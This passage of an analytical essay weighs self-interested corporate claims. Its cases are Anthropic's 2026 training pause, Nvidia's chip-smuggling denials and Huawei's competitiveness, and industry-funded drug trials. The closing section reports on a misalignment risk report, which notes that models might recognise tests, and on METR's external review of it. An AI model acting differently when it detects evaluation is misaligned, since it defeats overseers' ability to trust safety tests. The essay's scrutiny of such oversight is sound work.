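- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but the company can earn some of the money back, for instance by making a model easier to understand and therefore easier to sell.

"Decoding Intentions" gives Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude model in 2022 as an example of an installment cost. Anthropic waited until another company had released something similar, giving up revenue to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market, so in hindsight the decision was probably expensive. It is harder to know how much Anthropic expected to lose, since a new company might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway.

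Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The *New York Times* reported that Altman objected to the paper because it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and that he thought this was dangerous for OpenAI during a federal investigation. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman's point about a director's duties was reasonable, but it did not answer the paper's analysis. If anything, the praise for Anthropic was more credible because it came from a competitor's director.

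The four kinds describe when and how a company pays, but a cost of any kind can fail Spence's condition.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic postponed the *pretraining* of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

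A pause in pretraining, like the delay of the first Claude, sets a lab back further the longer it lasts, and outsiders can't easily measure the loss. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for later stages of training. If so, it lost little. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could settle the matter by showing independent evaluators its training schedule from before the decision.

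Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. This may cost the company more than the training delay, because it can lose customers as soon as a rival releases something better.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that it later moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic loses their work on new products every month the transfers last, but commercial benefits offset much of that loss. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop rivals from stealing its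 weights, and customers pay for models that follow instructions. The transfers are therefore good evidence that Anthropic worries about security and weaker evidence that it expects a catastrophe.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. That is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei called the wait an experiment, so the company could drop it without breaking a promise.

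Embedded evaluators come closest to meeting Spence's condition. Any company that lets outsiders watch loses some secrecy, but one that has misled the public about its safety practices also risks exposure. The evaluators can support claims about Anthropic's conduct, but not about how dangerous AI will become. They must also be free to report what they find. Karpf asks who will pay them, and expects that people who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers earn will eventually apply for jobs there. He also points out that banks accept such supervisors because the law requires it. METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that it is willing to offend the company. But evaluators still have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic if it can end the arrangement when it likes.

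### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open on 30 November, after Amodei's announcement. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean report on the day's trading). The rise does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing.

But investors had other news to react to. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break the encryption that protects much of the internet, and Reuters reported on Monday that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. Shares in several security companies rose 8% to 12% that day, and Alphabet's rose 7.4%. Anthropic's shares had also been recovering before the essay appeared, rising roughly 17% from about $79 five days earlier to about $92 at the previous close. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s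 Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) gives figures that imply the $79 price.

The rumours may not fully explain the rise in the shares. By Monday evening it was clear that Anthropic's findings concerned newer encryption standards meant to resist future quantum computers. But Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares were still holding their gains on Tuesday morning. Investors may have thought that the delay would improve Anthropic's reputation with customers, or that it made regulation more likely and Anthropic would cope with that better than its rivals.

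The delay could have been costly even if it caused the entire rise in Anthropic's value, because an honest company sends a costly signal when it expects to gain more than the signal costs. But if announcing a six-week delay adds $190 billion to a company's value, the gain probably far exceeds the cost for sincere and insincere companies alike, so the announcement no longer shows which companies are sincere. However, Amodei could hardly have counted on that reaction. He also announced the delay eleven days after the stock-market debut, for which Anthropic had already raised $81 billion, so a fall in the share price would not have reduced that sum.

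### Days or months

A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has tried to estimate how much a delay would improve safety. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

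| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
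| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay has the smallest effect because it happens once and other research continues. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate of that effect. A waiting period applies again to each new model, so its effects add up to more than a single wait, but not to years, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

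Both sets of estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. Still, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and by these estimates his proposed waiting period would provide at most four or five months. Anthropic's own steps would provide about one month if it kept to the 14-day wait throughout.

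### What employees say

Public evidence suggests that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are no calmer about the danger than the companies' official statements. One might expect them to be calmer if the companies were exaggerating for gain. *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. These companies compete fiercely, so a rule that helped one at the others' expense would be unlikely to attract them all. They could all gain from a rule that kept newcomers out, though the letter did not ask for one.

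Some employees went further than their employers. Altman said that the industry "may have to pace" development, while Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. The difference is smaller at Anthropic, because the company endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it. Employees who sign such letters are not a random sample, and those who think the danger is exaggerated may say nothing.

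Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI safety. On the day of the company's stock-market debut, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. He had nothing to gain from rules that protect Anthropic, and he gave up a job at a company that, according to Karpf, advertises entry-level positions at around $400,000 a year. By Spence's condition, his resignation is a stronger signal than a signature, since someone who didn't believe in the danger would have had little reason to leave. But Anthropic has hired thousands of people, and a few of them would probably resign over safety even if the danger were small.

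### Too much alarm, or too little?

Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win favourable rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a short article in the conservative magazine *National Review*, says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. This is an overstatement, because Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. But their support doesn't answer Sacks's objection, since they run large AI companies too.

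Other critics think Anthropic does too little. Lifland supports risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. He does not believe Amodei's suggestion that a domestic slowdown can make the risk "very small", because the necessary work may take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that it makes other labs hurry by competing for the lead. Days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

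These critics have no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, and they think the danger is greater than the company says. If they are right, Amodei's warnings are not exaggerated, and his commercial interest shows instead in how little he asks of his own company. The critics are not neutral, since people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to join such groups, and alarm can bring them attention and donations. But Sacks's theory does not explain why they would want Anthropic itself to stop.

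Both complaints could be partly true, because Anthropic's incentive to exaggerate danger becomes an incentive to understate it when the remedy would be to stop training its own models. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic would lose its main business if governments tried a pause, so his claim that one is infeasible should be discounted as much as the company's warnings about open weights.

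## Nvidia on chip smuggling and Chinese competition

Anthropic has a reason to downplay danger when the remedy would stop it from training models. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has had a reason to do so for longer, because the US government regards sales of Nvidia's best chips to China as a national security threat. Nvidia benefits if officials think that few of these chips are smuggled into China and that Chinese rivals could replace them anyway.

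US rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have extended limits to most of the world from 15 May, but President Trump scrapped it that month. In December 2025 he agreed to let China buy the H200, one of Nvidia's older AI chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

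Looser controls give Nvidia access to what its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the world's largest market. Its stake in claims about smuggling is less obvious. Nvidia earns as much from a smuggled chip as from a legal one, since somebody bought it, but every proven case strengthens the argument for inspections and for limits on the countries that smugglers ship through. In 2025 Nvidia argued that there was no sign of smuggling, though it could have argued that smuggling was so common that controls were pointless.

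### Lobsters and baby bumps

Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers in most countries could have purchased up to the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, argued for lowering this limit because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it. Anthropic wrote that documented smuggling cases involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips with live lobsters.

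*Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson, who replied that American firms should not "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in the ways Anthropic had described. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

Both stories had a basis in fact. According to TechSpot, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 for trying to smuggle 70 graphics cards alongside 617 pounds of lobsters, and a woman entered China with 202 Intel processors hidden under a false belly. But Intel processors are not the AI chips in dispute, and 70 cards would not train a leading model. Anthropic had used its most colourful evidence to illustrate a serious claim about hundreds of millions of dollars, and Nvidia attacked that evidence without answering the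 claim.

On 17 May Huang went further, saying in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said that Nvidia's latest system weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it in a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves very carefully.

### What the smugglers were doing

In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors alleged that workers for another man in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and that the paperwork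 described the chips as generic computer parts. The scheme was running when Huang spoke, and the weight of Nvidia's newest system was irrelevant to it because the smugglers were shipping other products as ordinary freight.

By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Outside researchers have tried to estimate how much more went undetected:

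- CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, though the think tank called the data patchy and probably unreliable.
- Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, which used sales contracts and company documents to trace $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months.
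- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

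The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, but even the bottom is incompatible with an absence of smuggling.

Much of this came out after May 2025, so it would be unfair to judge Huang's statement by it. But he already knew that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, on suspicion of breaking export controls. The investigation began in 2024, and Huang later testified that he learned of it that year. In May 2025, the month of his denial, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. An investigation does not prove diversion, but people who heard Huang say "no evidence" in Taipei would not have guessed that one was under way.

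Even an honest report of finding no evidence is weak if the speaker barely looked. If smuggling is widespread, a seller that inspects its customers' data centres might have an 80% chance of finding signs of it, while one that rarely looks might have a 10% chance. Finding nothing would then cut the odds of widespread smuggling by 80% in the first case but by only 10% in the second. Huang's remark that customers monitored themselves suggests that Nvidia was closer to the second case.

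### Under oath

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. He also said publicly for the first time that Nvidia had concerns about Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, weeks after his statement in Taipei. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his explanation that Megaspeed's staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" when Nvidia inspected its data centres. Milgrom's argument about withheld evidence implies that Nvidia was right to count this against Megaspeed, but Nvidia did not make its concerns public for almost 18 months.

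Huang's admission is against his own interest because it invites stricter controls and supports accusations that he misled investors, such as the one Senator Elizabeth Warren made at the hearing. A chief executive in his position would often deny smuggling whether or not it was happening, but would almost never admit to it if it wasn't.

The setting mattered too, because lying under oath to Congress is a crime. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the chairman, Tim Scott, telling Huang to "think carefully before you answer" and demanding that Nvidia preserve every relevant record. House members had questioned Huang for more than 11 hours two days earlier, so they could compare his two sets of answers.

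The expected cost of a lie is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure, and a hearing raises both. Suppose a denial is worth $100 million to a company because it wards off new rules. In an interview, a false denial might have a 5% chance of exposure and cost $200 million in lost trust if exposed. Its expected cost is then $10 million, so the lie is profitable. Under oath, with records preserved and prosecutors questioning customers, the figures might be 40% and $1 billion, for an expected cost of $400 million, which is more than the denial is worth. A true denial carries little risk in either setting. The hearing therefore gave Huang the chance to make a credible denial, and he did not make one.

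But Huang's admission told senators little about smuggling that they did not already know. After a guilty plea and 17 sets of charges, a flat denial would have destroyed his credibility. The admission also fitted Nvidia's defence that it obeys the rules but cannot control what happens to its chips further down the supply chain. It left open how many chips had gone to China and what Nvidia knew, the two points on which the company now has the most at stake. Penalties can be heavy. Fortune (2026) reported that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, faced a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China.

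Huang described what Nvidia knew only in terms of his beliefs. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. When Warren challenged his earlier denials, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. To prove such a statement false, someone would have to show what Huang thought at the time. Scrutiny makes false statements riskier, but it also encourages witnesses to choose statements that are hard to disprove. The internal records that Scott wants preserved are the best way to test such statements.

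Nvidia could also offer better evidence than testimony. Huang said the company had developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. If Nvidia can share the results confidentially with the Commerce Department and does not, officials should assume they are unfavorable to the company.

### What "no evidence of wrongdoing" rests on

Nvidia denies breaking the law, and investigators have reported no evidence that it did. On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated that there was no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). The chair of the House committee on China said Huang was not credible.

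As with Huang's conclusion in 2025, the weight of Blanche's depends on how hard anyone had looked. Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) reported that the department had not formally investigated Huang. Instead, the department relied on its investigations of two customers, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer. Nvidia was not a target of those investigations and supplied documents and interviews for them. People close to the matter said the conclusion could change as the investigations continue. Blanche's conclusion is still better evidence than Huang's own denial, because investigators who go through a suspected smuggler's records might well find signs that the supplier knew. But Blanche is not disinterested, because President Trump had pressed for Huang's return after Huang resigned as chief executive in November.

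The Megaspeed investigation is also in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated a *New York Times* report that Nvidia had got the Commerce Department to stop its investigation. Eight days later, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Justice had taken the lead after officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. Both accounts could be partly true.

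### How close is Huawei?

Nvidia also argued that controls would hand the market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In spring 2025 Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia's absence "will not stop demand and competitors like Huawei are already stepping in". He said Huawei was rapidly expanding its efforts to build AI data centres in other countries.

Nvidia's praise for Huawei would be more believable because it could worry Nvidia's own investors and customers, but it also served Nvidia's interest with regulators.

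Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei about four years behind. The fuller report by Epoch AI, where they work, gives these estimates for the two companies' current products:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Computing power made in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
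| Chips linked in one high-speed system | 384 | 72 |
| Memory speed per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. It does better at linking many weak chips together, and it may match Nvidia on memory speed per dollar, though that depends on an assumed price of $20,000 for its chip.

Satellite images also show the gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use, then worked out which chips it probably held. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites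 likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Recent evidence undercuts Huang's picture of Huawei taking over markets abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The smuggling figures also weaken Huang's case, because Chinese buyers would probably not have risked buying hundreds of thousands of illegal Nvidia chips if Huawei's had been a good substitute.

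Huawei's chips are still useful, because a lab can serve millions of customers with chips that are years behind the best if it has enough chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

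### Nvidia's argument about the long run

The best version of Nvidia's argument is that export controls make Huawei improve faster than it otherwise would, which could be true even if Huawei is still far behind. Much of Nvidia's advantage lies in CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. If they can't, they have to make Huawei's software work, and every bug they fix helps later customers. Export controls would then guarantee a market for chips that buyers would not otherwise choose, as the Montreal Protocol did for DuPont's CFC substitutes. Once Chinese labs have built popular open-weight models around Huawei's chips, users elsewhere may want those chips too.

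Some people who don't sell chips share some of this worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that excessive controls could cut American companies off from major markets and endanger the US lead in AI, but it also recommended keeping limits that vary by country and doing more to stop smuggling.

The weak point is that demand for Huawei's chips already exceeds what it can make. Epoch AI finds that the main limit on its output is the supply of high-speed memory. Separate US controls on chip-making machines also limit production. Extra demand can help Huawei improve its software now, but Huawei cannot make many more chips until those shortages ease, which for memory may begin around 2028. Even then, if Nvidia's output doubled every year and Huawei's tripled, Huawei would need about eight years to close a 25-fold gap.

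Selling chips to China immediately adds to its computing power. An H200 performs calculations about as fast as an H100, so one million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. The sales permitted since January could help test Nvidia's argument. If the argument is right, Chinese labs that can buy H200s should put less work into Huawei's software than labs that can't.

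### Anthropic's stake in the controls

Nvidia had a point when it accused Anthropic of seeking an advantage. Export controls deprive DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic's other Chinese competitors of computing power, and Anthropic has no chip sales to lose. In April 2025, Anthropic's warning about smuggling and Nvidia's denial both deserved less weight because each company had a commercial stake. The warning turned out to be right and, if anything, understated the problem.

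Anthropic's broader case for controls is harder to test. In 2025 it wrote that DeepSeek's difficulties in getting chips showed that controls work. In a later policy paper, according to The Decoder, it said Chinese labs were close to the frontier partly because of smuggling and their use of American chips in foreign data centres. Both statements can be true, since controls can limit the supply of chips even when some labs get around them. But if Anthropic would ask for tighter controls whether Chinese labs were falling behind or keeping up, the labs' progress is not evidence for its position.

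Anthropic forecast that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times those of countries with the latest American technology. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as much peak computing speed as a dollar spent on Huawei's newest chip. This comparison leaves out electricity costs and Huawei's weaker software, which would widen the gap, so the forecast could still prove right.

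## What the cases share, and how to weigh a new claim

Nvidia denied that chip smuggling was happening, and Anthropic warned about it. Each statement served the company that made it, but only the warning was right. The outcomes of the eight cases are just as mixed.

| Claim | Stake | Who tested it | Time to an answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T: only its own equipment can protect the network | Equipment rentals | A court, the FCC, an expert panel | Over 20 years | False, though bad equipment could do harm |
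| Car makers: the 1975 exhaust limits are out of reach | Cost of compliance | The EPA, Honda, suppliers | About 10 years | Probably right about 1975, wrong about "ever" |
| DuPont: CFC substitutes need ten more years of research | CFC sales | DuPont, once limits were likely | 11 years | About four years' work once there was a market |
| Drug makers: copies need more tests | Sales lost to generics | The FDA | Now 150 days by law | About one petition in ten succeeded |
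| OpenAI: start-ups cannot compete in training foundation models | Fewer rivals | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 3 years | False, except perhaps on $10 million |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is too dangerous for general release | Reputation and customers, against lost sales | Security firms, a government institute | Weeks to months | Strong evidence on building attacks, weaker on finding flaws |
| AI labs: AI is dangerous enough to slow down | Rules that burden rivals, against their own growth | Nobody directly | Open | Open |
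| Nvidia: no evidence of chip diversion | Looser export controls | Prosecutors, researchers | 5 months to a guilty plea | False |

### What the outcomes have in common

Every claimant in the table had a stake, so having one cannot explain why some were right and others wrong. The breadth of their claims explains more. Broad claims such as AT&T's failed, while narrower versions often held. "Impossible" often meant impossible by a certain date or at a certain price, as with DuPont's substitutes and Altman's remark about start-ups.

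Trying to build the technology settled more than arguing about it did. The builders of the ARPANET and of DeepSeek's V3 each had an answer within about four years, while makers of telephone attachments, who needed permission, argued for decades. When outsiders could not build the product themselves, the next best option was to test it, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Neither method can show in advance whether a forecast is right, which is one reason the labs' case for slowing down remains unresolved.

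### The claims nobody remembers

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often claims made by companies with a competitive stake are false. Suppose such companies make 100 claims of infeasibility and 40 are false. Half of the false ones become well known, because a rival succeeds and people retell the story. Only a tenth of the true ones become well known, because people soon forget a project that nobody manages to build. Then 20 of the 26 well-known claims are false, which is 77%, almost double the real rate of 40%.

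The eight cases also leave out false warnings that kept a product off the market, because nobody tested them. Only the drug petitions have anything close to a full count. An official who needs a starting probability should count every similar claim over some period, including those that caused no dispute.

### How far funding shifts results

Medicine offers a broader measure, because both companies and independent funders pay for trials of drugs and devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research. It combined 75 studies, which had compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked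 and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent trials were favourable on each measure, the shares for company-funded trials would be about 64% and 67%.

The conclusions of company-funded studies also agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. That figure comes from only six papers, but it is a reason to read a company's data before its summary.

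Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Company-funded trials assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other trials, and were better at concealing who was taking which treatment. Sismondo points to choices that such checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, pick a favourable dose or group of patients, and publish its successes more often than its failures.

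How much to discount a company's claim depends on which drugs produce the extra favourable results, and the ratio of 1.27 doesn't show that. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial is favourable for 70% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Overall, 45% of independent trials are favourable, and multiplying by 1.27 gives 57% for company-funded trials. The likelihood ratio for a favourable company-funded result would fall to about 1.6 if all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, but would stay at 3.5 if both rates rose in proportion. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

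The shift can be larger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. If the odds were otherwise even, the chance of a favourable outcome would rise from 50% to between 80% and 89%. AI companies' reports about their own models rarely have the safeguards of a drug trial, such as a method fixed in advance, so the drug figures may understate the problem in those reports.

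### Restate the claim so that it can fail

An invented case shows how an official might weigh a new claim. Alder sells access to a closed AI model that imitates voices. Birch, a smaller rival, is about to release an open-weight model that can copy a voice from ten seconds of audio. Alder tells the government that the release would be disastrous and that no safeguard could prevent the damage.

"Disastrous" could describe almost any outcome, so the official asks Alder for an amount, a deadline and a comparison. Alder predicts that within a year of the release, criminals using Birch's model will steal $200 million more from bank customers than they would have without it. The claim about safeguards becomes a prediction that a competent engineer can remove Birch's safeguards within a week, which the official can test by hiring an engineer to try. If Alder had refused to give a figure, the official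 could have proposed one and asked whether Alder accepted it.

### Map the stakes in both directions

Alder gains customers if the government blocks Birch's release, but loses if the resulting rule also covers closed models or if banks start to fear all voice software. Birch gains if its release goes ahead. The banks would bear some of the fraud losses, so they have reason to take fraud seriously, but they would also like AI companies to pay for preventing it. Officials have stakes too. California's pollution board approved devices it was dissatisfied with because it wanted to force the car makers to act.

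The official then asks what Alder would say if its claim were false. Given its stake, it would probably say much the same, so suppose its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A count of all earlier warnings about open voice models suggests that one in ten came true. By the odds rule, Alder's warning raises the probability that its claim is true from 10% to 14%.

### Compare words with spending, hiring and documents

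Alder's records show that it hired 30 fraud investigators a year before Birch announced its model. The official thinks a company would do this 40% of the time if such fraud is a serious threat and 20% of the time if it isn't, so the hiring raises the official's probability that the threat is serious to 25%. If Alder had hired 30 lobbyists instead, that would not have been evidence of fraud.

Real records are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Calvin listed actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the end of a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with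 actions that cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He said the spending was ordinary business from before his call for a slower pace.

The spending is weak evidence either way. It fits a company that exaggerates the danger as well as one that fears AI but wants to influence the industry from a leading position, which is how Amodei describes Anthropic. A better test will be whether Anthropic spends less on speeding up research after Amodei's call.

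Calvin also cited a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, whereas Amodei's November essay mostly left states free to go further. Amodei may have changed his mind after the criticism, and Anthropic's next draft would be a way to check.

### Hear opponents who also have stakes

Birch says its model adds little to the danger, but it would say so even if that were false, so the official asks for proof. Birch shows that criminals already use older open models and that bank losses have barely risen. The official judges this evidence half as likely if Alder is right as if Alder is wrong, so the probability that Alder is right falls back to 14%.

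Governments often gather such replies by inviting written comments, which may contain little evidence. In the comments on American AI rules that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses cited research articles 83% less often than web pages. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, including far more law and government material. An official may therefore find better evidence for an industry's position in its trade association's comment than in comments from individual businesses.

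Opponents also cite their own work. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and a preprint can be sound, but before relying on one, an official can ask an outside specialist to read it.

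Tran and colleagues also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time they referred to public comments. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

### Get independent access

The official asks a government laboratory to try Birch's model on the voice checks of five banks. Before the test, everyone agrees that fooling three or more counts as success. The official expects success 80% of the time if Alder's claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Success would raise the probability that the claim is true from 14% to 57%, and failure would lower it to under 4%.

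METR's work at Anthropic shows how much harder this is with a real frontier lab. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed *misalignment*, the possibility that the company's models pursue goals nobody intended, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July. That conclusion suits Anthropic, since a higher risk would be a reason to delay its products. But the company also listed limitations, for instance that its models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

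In October, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, but it made no cuts, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese article on METR's internal access at Anthropic, reports that METR agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance may not extend to a more capable model.

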